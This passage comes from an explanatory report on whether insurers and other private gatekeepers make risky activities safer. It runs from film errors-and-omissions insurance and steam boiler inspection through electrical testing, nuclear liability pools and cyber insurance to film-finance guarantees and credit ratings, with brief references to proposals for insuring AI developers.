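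Before 2007, insurers usually insisted on a licence. They accepted fair use only case by case and after long negotiation, according to the International Documentary Association's *Fair Use Put to Good Use*. Between January and May 2007, the four insurers that American documentary makers used most (AIG, MediaPro, ChubbPro and OneBeacon) all announced that they would cover fair use. According to the Center for Media & Social Impact's *Insurer accepts Fair Use claims!*, National Union, an AIG company, accepted claims based on the Statement if a lawyer's letter supported them. Chubb also wanted a lawyer to confirm that the film followed the Statement.

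Stanford's Fair Use Project also helped Media/Professional Insurance by agreeing to defend certain films free of charge if they complied with the Statement. Stanford CIS (2007) announced that the insurer would cover the copyright liability if the defence failed. The International Documentary Association reported at the time that the company expected to charge between $200 and $2,000 on top of the normal premium. The insurer also required an opinion from a lawyer on an approved list, which initially had only six names.

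These measures dealt with different parts of the insurer's problem. The Statement gave underwriters a standard they could apply to every film. The lawyer's letter meant that someone the insurer trusted had looked at each clip. Free legal defence removed most of the expected cost. In the earlier example, if the filmmaker pays nothing for lawyers, the expected cost of going without a licence falls from $11,000 to $1,000, below the $3,000 licence fee. But National Union's announcement mentioned only the Statement and the letter, so free defence may not have been essential.

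The change seems to have lasted, at least for documentaries. In a later survey of 489 documentary makers, Aufderheide and Sinnreich found that fair use had gone from "exotic and occasional" in 2004 to "commonly employed". Aufderheide had led the campaign for the *Documentary Filmmakers Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use*, so a survey by someone else would be more convincing. But Gibson, who had expected the campaign to fail, agreed in 2020 that it had made a real difference to documentaries. QBE's 2015 application still allowed for fair use, and the Documentary Producers Alliance still offered the Statement to producers on its website in 2024. There is less reason to think that feature films have changed as much, because they usually have more money for licences and the Statement was not written for them.

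### What nobody has counted

No public source seems to have the figures needed to judge how well underwriters do their job. These include how many films they insured, how many they turned down, and how many of the insured films led to claims, as well as how much each claim cost and whether the application had mentioned the problem. Insurers know what they have paid, but they have little reason to publish it, and settlements are often confidential.

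Court records are public, and Film Suits' *12 Monkeys* page is part of a searchable database of film lawsuits. But a list of lawsuits does not show how many films had no trouble, and it leaves out disputes that ended with a letter and a payment, which may be the majority. If other filmmakers share Stone's fear of losing their insurance, some may settle small claims themselves, which would make even the insurers' records incomplete.

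If 20 out of 1,000 insured films led to claims, the underwriters might have chosen well, the lawyers might have removed the problems beforehand, or most films might have been harmless from the start. A researcher would need to compare similar films with and without an underwriter's review to tell these explanations apart. Even that comparison would not show how many lawful scenes the filmmakers had cut.

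Low premiums suggest that claims are uncommon or usually small, but they do not show how much of that is due to the underwriter. Clearance sometimes misses obvious problems and sometimes removes lawful material, though the evidence is not good enough to say how often either happens.

### Harm that leads to no claim

An E&O underwriter asks whether someone might sue over a film, and whether they might win. This leaves out harm that gives nobody a legal claim. In the United States, for instance, relatives generally cannot sue for defamation of someone who has died, so a documentary that spread lies about that person could hurt the family and mislead its audience without much risk to the insurer.

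The filmmakers behind *Innocence of Muslims* deceived Cindy Garcia, an American actress who appeared in it, about what kind of film it was. Some people blamed the film for violence in several countries, though others disputed this. Garcia tried to use copyright law to have it taken down, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that she had no copyright interest in it, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Gets It Right The Second Time* (2015). No underwriter had approved the film, because it appeared on YouTube, which does not require E&O insurance. But even a careful underwriter would have been looking for people with a good legal claim, who are a smaller group than the people a film might harm.

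The clearance process can also cause harm of this kind. When Else replaced *The Simpsons* in *Sing Faster*, the documentary became safer to insure but showed something that had not happened. Else told the interviewers, "Who loses is the audience in the end", and the audience had no grounds to sue.

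## When have insurers made a dangerous technology safer?

Film insurers mostly try to avoid lawsuits, but insurers of steam boilers, electrical goods and nuclear reactors have tried to prevent explosions, fires and meltdowns. Legal scholars disagree about how often such efforts leave people safer than they would be without insurance.

### The dispute

In the 2012 article *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar and his coauthor Kyle Logue argued that insurance can reduce moral hazard rather than create it. Their first reason is competition. Suppose sprinklers cost a factory $1,000 a year and cut its expected fire losses by $3,000. An insurer that requires sprinklers can lower the premium by $2,500, leaving the factory $1,500 better off and the insurer $500 better off. A rival that ignores sprinklers has to charge more and will lose the customer.

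Insurers may also pay for precautions that help people other than the buyer. A condensed version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so drivers buy it less often than they should. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of the benefit than a single driver does, and insurers often gave a 20% discount to drivers who installed one. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not think insurers are always better than government agencies, and concede that "the profit motive is not a panacea".

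The best-known critics of this idea are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who, as Trout notes, named it the "regulation thesis". They argued in 2022 that its supporters often make the wrong comparison. For example, an uninsured factory might have average fire losses of $10,000 a year. After it buys insurance, the owner becomes careless and losses rise to $15,000. The insurer then demands inspections, which bring losses down to $12,000. The inspections worked, but the factory is still more dangerous than it was without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard this as damage control, and think it describes almost everything insurers do to reduce risk. To prove the regulation thesis, supporters would have to show that losses fell below $10,000.

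*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers acting together could profit from more harm, because harm increases demand for their policies. But an insurer still gains from preventing claims on policies it has already sold.

Some of the best measurements come from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* used fourteen years of data on individual sites and found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% when a state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners turned to private insurers. Ben-Shahar and Logue estimate that Michigan had about 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved $400 million. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them.

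This is good evidence that premiums can change behaviour. But the study compared private insurance with a public fund that also paid for clean-ups. That is like showing a fall from $15,000 to $12,000 in the factory example. It doesn't show how careful the owners would have been if they had faced the whole bill.

### Steam boilers

On July 13, 1867, a boiler exploded at the Fulton Cotton Mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, killing six people, including an 11-year-old boy on his first day at work. The boiler was less than two years old, and its maker had already patched it three times. The mill's engineer had told the girls who worked there to run to the roof of a neighbouring building if anything happened. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* reports that witnesses blamed weak iron, a shortage of water and an explosive gas. The coroner's jury concluded that it did not know the cause.

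The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had opened in Connecticut a year earlier. Its founders belonged to a club of young businessmen who had spent years discussing boiler explosions. According to the company's own history, they believed that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would both give owners a reason to accept inspections and guarantee the quality of those inspections.

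The Manchester Steam Users' Association in England had already tried inspection without insurance. From 1855 it sent engineers to examine its members' boilers, but it paid nothing if one burst, because its committee thought insurance would encourage carelessness. Bartrip recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that some customers wanted inspectors with money at stake, and competing insurers took much of the business. In 1864 the association gave in and offered a financial guarantee on the boilers it inspected.

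Hartford's policies were cheap. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 to $60 a year, depending on the steam pressure, according to Fitch's 1916 paper for actuaries, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. About half of all premiums went to inspection. A boiler insurer paid engineers to visit the factory and inspect the boilers, whereas a film underwriter mostly reads what the applicant sends in.

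In February 1869 Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers, as Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported. They made 261 external examinations and only 84 internal ones, for which the owner had to shut the boiler down. They also tested 18 boilers by hydraulic pressure, which means filling the boiler with water and raising the pressure to find weak points. Fitch gives a full list of what the inspectors found in 1915, from which these are examples:

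| Defect | Cases found | Cases judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral scale stuck to the metal, which can make it overheat | 42,673 | 1,557 |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 |
| Faulty pressure gauge | 7,958 | 1,050 |
| Overloaded safety valve | 1,489 | 453 |
| No pressure gauge | 40 | 40 |
| All defects, including others | 178,992 | 22,077 |

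Many of these faults were easy to fix once noticed. But inspection could miss a fatal weakness. *Farm Collector* reprinted an account from *American Machinist* of a well-kept boiler that exploded at its normal pressure. One of the dead was Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

The national figures don't show an obvious improvement in Hartford's early decades. The company counted 170 explosions in 1880, with 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1897 it counted 365. The number of boilers was also growing fast, so the risk from each one may have fallen. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, puts the total at about 100,000 boilers in 1890 and says that more than 2,000 exploded in the decade after 1880. That is roughly one boiler in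 500 each year, or slightly more. Showing what Hartford achieved would require comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones, and none of these figures separates the two.

By 1888 Hartford had found 93,022 dangerous defects in 799,582 inspections, and the engineering handbook *Steam* inferred that more than one ordinary boiler in nine was dangerous. But one boiler could have several defects, and many defects would never have caused an explosion, so the count doesn't show how many explosions the inspections prevented.

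British evidence gives more reason for doubt. Britain had at least 100,000 boilers in 1870, and independent engineers inspected fewer than 20,000 of them. One witness told Parliament that the firms paying for inspection were the ones already looking after their equipment. If a boiler failed inspection, the insurer could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept running rejected boilers, occasionally with disastrous results. Other owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection. With so little to lose, the insurer sometimes didn't bother to inspect.

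Even so, British deaths from boiler explosions fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 between 1881 and 1885. Private inspection may have helped, but Bartrip also points to better riveting, a new law on employers' liability, and the replacement of wrought iron with stronger mild steel.

In the United States, Hartford also influenced people who never bought its policies. It wrote standards for building boilers in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in March 1905, the state endorsed rules that included pressure limits. ASME then wrote a national code, with an insurance engineer on the committee. Hartford also had a seat on a committee that helped draft California's boiler rules in 1915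 and 1916, according to a history from the California Department of Industrial Relations. State inspectors formed a national board in 1919 to enforce a single code. Until then, a boiler might need a separate stamp for every state, and one official recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps.

Regulation could also work without insurers. Most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, and their boilers exploded often. Fitch noted that these explosions became less frequent after the federal government took control of boiler design and inspection. The admission is useful because Fitch was writing for the insurance profession, although it rested on only a year or two of figures. For steamboats, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found that an 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, but that boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from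 the beginning. It suggests that the government's research on boilers may have mattered more than its rules.

Hartford probably made its customers safer, since its inspectors found thousands of dangerous faults that owners had missed or ignored. Its standards may have mattered more, because state laws later imposed them on owners who would never have bought a policy.

### Electrical goods

The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 used electric light on an enormous scale in highly flammable buildings. Fire insurers brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. Merrill then persuaded insurers to pay for a permanent testing laboratory, which opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901. An association of fire insurers funded it in its early years, and fees from manufacturers later replaced that funding.

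The insurers had more reason to pay for safety research than any single manufacturer did. If a manufacturer paid to find out why a type of switch caught fire, its competitors could copy the safer design for free. Fire insurers had to pay for burned buildings no matter who had made the switch, so they could all reduce their claims by sharing the cost of a laboratory.

A manufacturer submits a sample, and UL's engineers test it for hazards such as overheating and electric shock. If the sample passes, the manufacturer may put the UL mark on the product. Inspectors also visit the factory to check that the goods made there match the sample. The manufacturer pays UL for this work, which creates a conflict of interest, but the mark would soon lose its value if it appeared on dangerous goods.

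Thornton's *The Market for Safety* calls UL, whose mark appears on products such as lamps and hair dryers, "an unsung hero of the market economy". Thornton was an economist at the Ludwig von Mises Institute, which favours free markets, and this description leaves out governments' role. Insurers helped write the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and states and cities later made versions of it law. Local inspectors usually want equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved, and federal workplace rules require such approval for much electrical equipment. No general federal law requires a UL mark on household appliances, and other laboratories now offer competing marks. But many retailers refuse goods without a safety mark, so a manufacturer that skips testing will struggle to sell its products.

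UL clearly succeeded as a gatekeeper, but it is harder to say how many fires it prevented, because fuses, wiring and building rules improved over the same period. The insurers also had a much easier job than film underwriters, because they could test one model of lamp and apply the result to every copy, while each film needs its own review.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American insurers could not offer enough cover for a serious reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, then $60 million per reactor. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total liability for an accident.

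Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. The current system for large reactors has two layers:

- The first $500 million comes from a policy that each operator must hold. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it, so no single company has to bear the whole loss.
- If the damage exceeds that amount, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. With around 95 reactors, this would raise about $15 billion.

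Operators owe nothing beyond these two layers, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide further compensation. The system also covers suppliers and others who might be liable, so victims don't need to work out which company's insurer should pay.

The second layer gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made that reason much stronger. The insurance pool eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost the owner roughly $1 billion, and its property insurance covered only $300 million.

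The industry created two organisations in response. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in 1979, sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants and gives each plant a confidential score. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), founded in 1980, is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. It first covered the cost of replacement electricity during long shutdowns and later added property damage. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's scores when setting premiums, so a plant with a poor inspection pays more. Its competitors have a reason to insist on this because they would share the cost of an accident.

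American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979. It's difficult to credit insurers with much of this improvement, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. Operators also had strong financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for every day it is shut down, so the threat of a long shutdown may matter more to its operator than a somewhat higher premium.

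The inspections also failed at least once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had built up over years, and federal inspectors, INPO and the insurers had all failed to stop it.

### Trout's two questions

Trout's 2025 article offers a way to explain these mixed results. Trout first asks what would make people take too little care without insurance, and then whether insurers are in a position to do better. Trout works for an AI insurance company that would benefit if governments relied more on insurance, although the company did not fund the work.

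A well-informed owner who had to pay for every accident would already buy any precaution worth its cost. An insurer can improve on that only if something keeps the owner from doing so. The owner may be unable to pay the full damages, may be overconfident, or may expect a government bailout. Competition can also discourage safety research when rivals can copy the results.

Suppose a company has $10 million in assets and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1,000. It would not spend $20,000 a year to halve the risk, because doing so would save it only $500. If the law required it to buy full insurance at a premium equal to the expected harm, the same precaution would cut its premium from $100,000 to $50,000 and be well worth the $20,000.

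Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Customers can put some pressure on a company by avoiding products with a bad reputation, but people who live near a reactor can't. Trout also considers the kind of risk and customer, the type of insurer, and how the insurance market is organised. He argues that insurance works better when the law makes one party responsible without a long dispute over fault, and proposes a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, for the largest AI developers.

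Independent film meets the first condition, since its producers are often judgment-proof. The underwriter can also check most of the risks before release. But precaution is worthwhile only until another dollar of it prevents just a dollar of harm, and film clearance sometimes goes past that point. For example, Jon Else's removal of *The Simpsons* from *Sing Faster* probably left no copyright owner better off.

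With boilers, the main problems were ignorance and overconfidence. Many owners treated explosions as acts of God, and injured workers rarely won compensation. Early Hartford policies covered the boiler, machinery and buildings but not claims by injured people, so the insurers' power came mainly from the owners' wish to protect their factories. Hartford was well placed to help because it specialised in boilers and its inspectors could see the defects first-hand. It was also the only American boiler insurer until 1883, so owners who disliked an inspector's advice could not switch to a more lenient company. They could still go without insurance, and state law eventually had to deal with those who did.

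Electrical goods fit the framework less well. Trout expects insurers to have less influence over products that injure their own buyers, because the market already gives manufacturers some reason to be careful. But buyers can't see the wiring inside a lamp, and a fire can spread to the house next door. UL addressed both the hidden danger and the shortage of shared research, without insurers having to insure lamp manufacturers.

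Nuclear power is the closest match to what Trout recommends. An accident could bankrupt the operator and harm thousands of strangers, the industry has few companies to watch, and a mutual insures them. But the Price-Anderson Act weakens the incentive insurance is supposed to provide. If an accident caused $100 billion in damage, insurers and operators would owe only about $16 billion, and no premium would reflect the rest.

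## When have insurers and other private gatekeepers failed?

Hartford's engineers examined boilers before the company insured them. In cyber insurance, film finance and credit rating, private gatekeepers approved risks after much weaker checks, and each market went wrong for a different reason.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for the cost of data breaches and attacks on a company's computers. It grew out of a change in liability in 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. Some of those people sued, and insurers then offered to pay the legal bills, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff. Schwarcz, with Kenneth Abraham, also disputes the claim that insurers usually make people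 safer.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market, because it expected insurance to improve security. Insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked, and would give discounts to customers who adopted them. They could also revise their requirements every year at renewal, whereas a government agency might take years to write a rule. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the market grew but that little of this happened.

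Most insurers assess an applicant with a long questionnaire. It might ask whether the company encrypts its data, updates its software regularly and uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. An honest "yes" can still mislead the insurer, because the company may have set up the encryption badly or forgotten to turn on MFA for some old accounts. To find these faults, the insurer would have to inspect a large, complicated network, and most insurers lack the technical expertise to do that.

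Because insurers learn little about each applicant's security, most base the premium on the company's revenue and industry. Suppose a manufacturer pays $40,000 a year for cover and spends $15,000 a year on better security, which cuts its expected claims from $30,000 to $10,000. If the premium stays the same, the insurer gains $20,000 and the manufacturer is $15,000 worse off. The premium therefore gives the manufacturer no reason to improve its security, though it may still think the money well spent because an attack also loses it customers and time, which no policy covers.

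In Ben-Shahar and Logue's account, competition should solve this problem, because a rival insurer would notice the safer customer and offer it a better price. That works only if the rival can check cheaply. If inspecting the manufacturer's network cost $25,000 a year, no insurer would do it to find a saving of $20,000. Competition can even weaken the checks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and customers press cyber insurers to keep assessments light. Many insurers still use questionnaires to avoid upsetting their clients.

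Insurers were also short of data. Apart from breaches of personal information, the law did not usually require companies to report attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. An insurer sees its own customers' claims, but even those records can be incomplete. The lawyers it supplies to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want a written record of the customer's safeguards, because someone suing the customer might obtain it. The insurer can therefore pay a claim without learning what would have stopped the attack. Even complete records would go out of date because attackers, unlike the electrical hazards UL tested for, change their methods when defences improve.

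The worst surprise was ransomware, in which intruders lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Many cyber policies reimburse ransoms, and each insurer has too little reason to refuse to pay them. If attackers want $300,000 and rebuilding the network would cost $1 million, the insurer saves $700,000 by paying. The attackers can spend the ransom on their next attack, but the next victim may be another insurer's customer. Victims rarely publicise ransom payments, so it is hard to establish how far the payments drove the increase in attacks.

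Cyber insurers also limit how much they sell, because one attack could hit many of their customers at once. Companies in every country and industry depend on the same few products, such as Windows and Amazon Web Services, so an insurer can't spread this risk the way it spreads fire risk. Many insurers exclude attacks sponsored by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure. These exclusions help keep insurers solvent, but an insurer has no financial reason to prevent attacks it doesn't cover.

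Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI insurance to fail in the same way, and would rather rely on regulation. They make an exception for harms that are frequent and easy to see, such as self-driving car crashes, because insurers can collect enough data to price them.

### An untrue answer

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. The hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. When ICS applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy in 2022, it disclosed the attack and said it had since improved its security. Its chief executive and a person responsible for network security signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrative access. Travelers sold it a policy that began on April 4. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) gives the policy's limit as $1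 million. ICS suffered another ransomware attack in May.

Travelers investigated and found that ICS had multi-factor authentication (MFA) only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy. Seven weeks later, ICS agreed in a joint filing with Travelers that the policy was void from the beginning and that nobody could claim under it for any past or future loss, Insurance Journal (2022) reported that August.

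No judge decided whether the answer was a lie or a mistake. An executive who knew that the firewall required a code might have signed in good faith. Either way, Travelers had good reason to look more closely, since the earlier hackers had used a stolen administrator's password, and MFA exists to make stolen passwords less useful. Travelers discovered the problem only when it had a claim to pay. Rescinding the policy saved it money but did not prevent the attack, and ICS bore the whole loss.

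The right to rescind may also make insurers less careful before they issue a policy. If an insurer can avoid paying customers who gave false answers, it saves less by catching those answers early. It still has some reason to check, because lawsuits are expensive and a judge might side with the customer.

A questionnaire can also miss a problem at one of the applicant's suppliers. In September 2025 an insurer owned by Chubb sued two suppliers of the staffing company CoWorx, which had suffered a ransomware attack the year before. The insurer, which had paid more than $500,000, alleged that one supplier, Congruity 360, had never set up MFA even though its contract required it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025). CoWorx could have answered every question about its own staff correctly without revealing such a gap at a supplier.

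### What cyber insurers achieved

Insurers seem to have helped spread MFA. By the time of the Travelers case, most of them required it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says MFA became standard because insurers were nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s. That probably gives insurers too much credit, because software companies and regulators were also promoting MFA, and their influence is hard to separate from the insurers'. But a company that can't buy insurance without MFA has a much stronger incentive to adopt it than one that would only lose a small discount. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require MFA, but object that insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best, so a common requirement may not be the most useful one.

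Checks have also improved since 2022. Data Center Knowledge's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* suggested that the ICS case could change how underwriters treat an applicant's own statements, and insurers now use the continuous scans that Trout describes. An outside scan can find an outdated server or an exposed login page, but it is much less likely to show whether an administrator already inside the network needs a second proof of identity. Travelers might therefore have scanned ICS and still missed the problem.

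Cyber insurance has done fairly well at paying for losses, which is why most customers bought it. It has failed to meet the standard the government set in 2012, although the spread of multi-factor authentication shows that insurers can enforce a simple precaution once they agree on it.

### Guaranteeing a film's income

In the 1990s, insurers began to guarantee the loans that financed films. If a finished film's revenue had not repaid the loan by an agreed date, the insurer paid the difference. E&O insurance and completion bonds did not cover this risk.

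Flashpoint, a company in Jersey, used this insurance to finance low-budget films. It picked the films, estimated what each would earn and grouped them into batches called *slates*. A trust company then lent investors' money to make the films, and the Australian insurer HIH promised to cover any shortfall. HIH passed most of the risk to *reinsurers*, companies that insure other insurers. The best account of the arrangement is in the English Court of Appeal's *HIH Casualty & General Insurance Ltd v JLT Risk Solutions Ltd* (2007), a later case between HIH and its broker.

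HIH also appointed Flashpoint as its risk manager. Flashpoint had to collect the revenue, send HIH regular reports, and make sure the producers kept to their budgets and schedules. HIH therefore relied for its information on the company that had chosen the films and raised the money for them.

The policies also made it very hard for HIH to refuse a claim. Investors wanted something as good as a guarantee, so HIH agreed not to reject claims on the grounds that someone had misrepresented or concealed a fact. Before the deal closed, HIH received written legal advice that insurers would be "in effect guaranteeing the financial success of the projects". It still insured three slates between August and December 1997.

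| Slate | Films promised | Films made | Share reinsured | HIH paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 6 | 5 | 80% | $15.6 million |
| H2 | 10 | 6 | 80% | $14.7 million |
| H3 | 5 | 4 | 87.5% | $25.1 million |
| Total | 21 | 15 | | $55.4 million |

The number of films mattered because a hit could make up for several flops. Suppose investors lend $30 million for six films costing $5 million each. Five of them earn only $3 million each, but the sixth earns $15 million, which is enough to repay the loan. If the producers spend the $30 million on the first five and never make the sixth, the films earn $15 million and the insurer owes the remaining $15 million. Something like this happened with H1, where the budget for six films was spent on five.

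In late 1998 and early 1999, HIH learned that films were missing from Flashpoint's reports. It still paid the investors in full between August 1999 and June 2000, and then asked the reinsurers for their share. Some reinsurers with small shares paid, but New Hampshire, Axa and Independent refused.

In May 2001, the Court of Appeal sided with the reinsurers in *HIH v. New Hampshire*. It held that the number of films was a *warranty*, which in English insurance law at the time meant a promise whose breach released the insurer from the policy. The contract did not use the word, but according to *Film finance the legal issues*, by the law firm CMS, Lord Justice Rix reasoned that the policy made sense only for a specific number of films, since each film's revenue helped to cover the others' losses. A court could not simply reduce the reinsurers' payment instead, because nobody could say how much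 an unmade film would have earned. HIH's promise not to complain about misstatements made no difference, because the investors had broken a term of the policy.

HIH had paid the investors money it did not owe, because its own policies contained the same warranty. If every reinsurer had paid, HIH would have recovered about $46 million and lost about $9 million. HIH then sued its broker for failing to warn it about the missing films. The trial judge agreed that the broker should have warned HIH, but found that a warning would not have changed the reinsurers' decision. He added that HIH would have been 70% to blame for any loss, mainly because it had paid the claims before the reinsurers agreed to contribute.

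HIH collapsed in March 2001 with losses of up to A$5.3 billion, so the film policies were a small part of its troubles. Flashpoint also failed and admitted misusing insurers' money, according to Insurance Insider's *Reinsurers Victorious on Film Claims*.

### Who had checked the films?

*HIH v. Chase Manhattan Bank* concerned loans that a group of banks led by Chase made for five films, including *The People vs. Larry Flynt* and Barbra Streisand's *The Mirror Has Two Faces*. All five reached cinemas, but their revenue fell short of the loans. Chase claimed about $16.5 million on its insurance policies for those two films alone, according to the High Court's *Hih Casualty and General Insurance Ltd and Others* (2000).

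Chase Manhattan Bank knew very little about the film business, as the law firm Humphreys notes, and relied on a broker, Heath, to arrange the insurance. Chase wanted to keep its cover whatever the broker or the producer had told the insurers. The policies therefore contained a "truth of statement" clause, under which Chase had no duty to tell the insurers anything and the insurers could not cancel because of false information from others. The main exception was a section of a questionnaire that a production company had to complete truthfully. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Ltd v Chase Manhattan Bank* (2001) sets out the clause in full.

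A risk manager was supposed to protect the insurers. But the insurers alleged that the man who did this work had also agreed, through his company, to obtain the insurance for the producer for a fee. In a related Australian case, a reinsurer alleged that the risk manager had received or expected incentive fees, and that an earlier risk manager had told Heath that insurers should stay out of the deal. The Federal Court of Australia's *Reinsurance Australia Corporation Limited v HIH Casualty and General Insurance Ltd* (2003) records these claims, but the judge stressed that none of the findings was final. In the English case, the defendants denied both negligence and fraud.

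English judges could interpret the clause without deciding who was telling the truth. In February 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the clause protected Chase if the broker had misled the insurers by mistake or through negligence, but not if the broker had committed fraud. A New York court went further and held that the same kind of clause protected the bank even against a claim of fraud. In both places, an insurer that had relied on a careless statement therefore had to pay.

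These clauses made sense from the bank's point of view. Chase could not vouch for a film budget it did not understand, and a policy that an insurer could cancel over someone else's error would have been poor security for a loan. The insurers accepted the clauses and charged high premiums for a high risk. An insurer that covers many films should expect some to fail, so a flop does not prove bad underwriting.

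The defence is weaker on checking. Chase relied on its broker, the insurers relied on a risk manager, and the reinsurers relied partly on the insurers. Each could reasonably think that someone else knew more about films. International Law Group's *Insurance* quotes Lord Hoffmann, a judge in the House of Lords, who warned that the players in this business "need to have their wits about them". He pointed out that fees, cost overruns and payments to stars could use up a lender's share of the revenue before the lender received anything. An underwriter without experience of film accounts would have struggled to judge that risk from a sales brochure.

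Insurers also took several years to learn that the business was losing money. Under one proposal to the Australian reinsurer, the bank could claim only if a film had not repaid its loan 39 months after delivery. The reinsurer alleged that Heath had promoted the product by saying that there had been no claims. Even if that was true, it would have meant very little, because the policies were too new for any claims.

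The market had largely disappeared by 2000. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that more than $1 billion was at stake in cases still awaiting trial, and that the insurers had admittedly moved into an area beyond their expertise.

### How credit ratings became necessary

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Their best rating, AAA, means they see almost no risk of default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate investigations panel. At a US House hearing in 2008, committee chairman Henry Waxman called the agencies "essential financial gatekeepers".

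Unlike an insurer, a credit rating agency doesn't have to pay a claim when a bond it rated highly defaults. It loses money only if its reputation suffers or someone sues it successfully.

Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscription. Around 1970, the rating agencies began charging issuers, the companies and banks selling the debt. Investors could then see the ratings for free, but the agencies' income now came from the people who wanted high ratings.

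Many investors had to use ratings because rules required some banks, insurance companies and pension funds to hold assets rated AAA or "investment grade", as the Senate report explains. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* calls such a rating a "regulatory license". An issuer needed it to reach a large group of buyers, whatever those buyers thought of the agency's work. If the rules accept a rating from any of the three agencies, an issuer has an incentive to choose the most lenient.

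Suppose a bank has bought $500 million of home loans and wants to sell the right to receive the repayments. It divides this right into layers, called *tranches*. Borrowers' repayments go first to the safest tranche, so the lower tranches absorb the first losses. One agency will rate the top tranche AAA only if the tranches below it total at least $100 million. Another agency would accept $75 million. With the second agency, the bank can sell $425 million of AAA securities rather than $400 million, so it hires that agency. This is known as ratings shopping. The stricter agency loses the fee and may relax its standards before the next deal.

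The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to a statement on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's website. Most of the increase came from complicated products such as mortgage securities. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, accused the agencies of letting Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money".

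### How the top-rated mortgage securities fared

The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks collected tranches with ratings such as BBB from many mortgage securities and put them into a new security, a *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). They then divided the CDO into new tranches and had those rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported that about 80% of these new tranches were rated AAA, even though they consisted mostly of the riskier parts of earlier deals.

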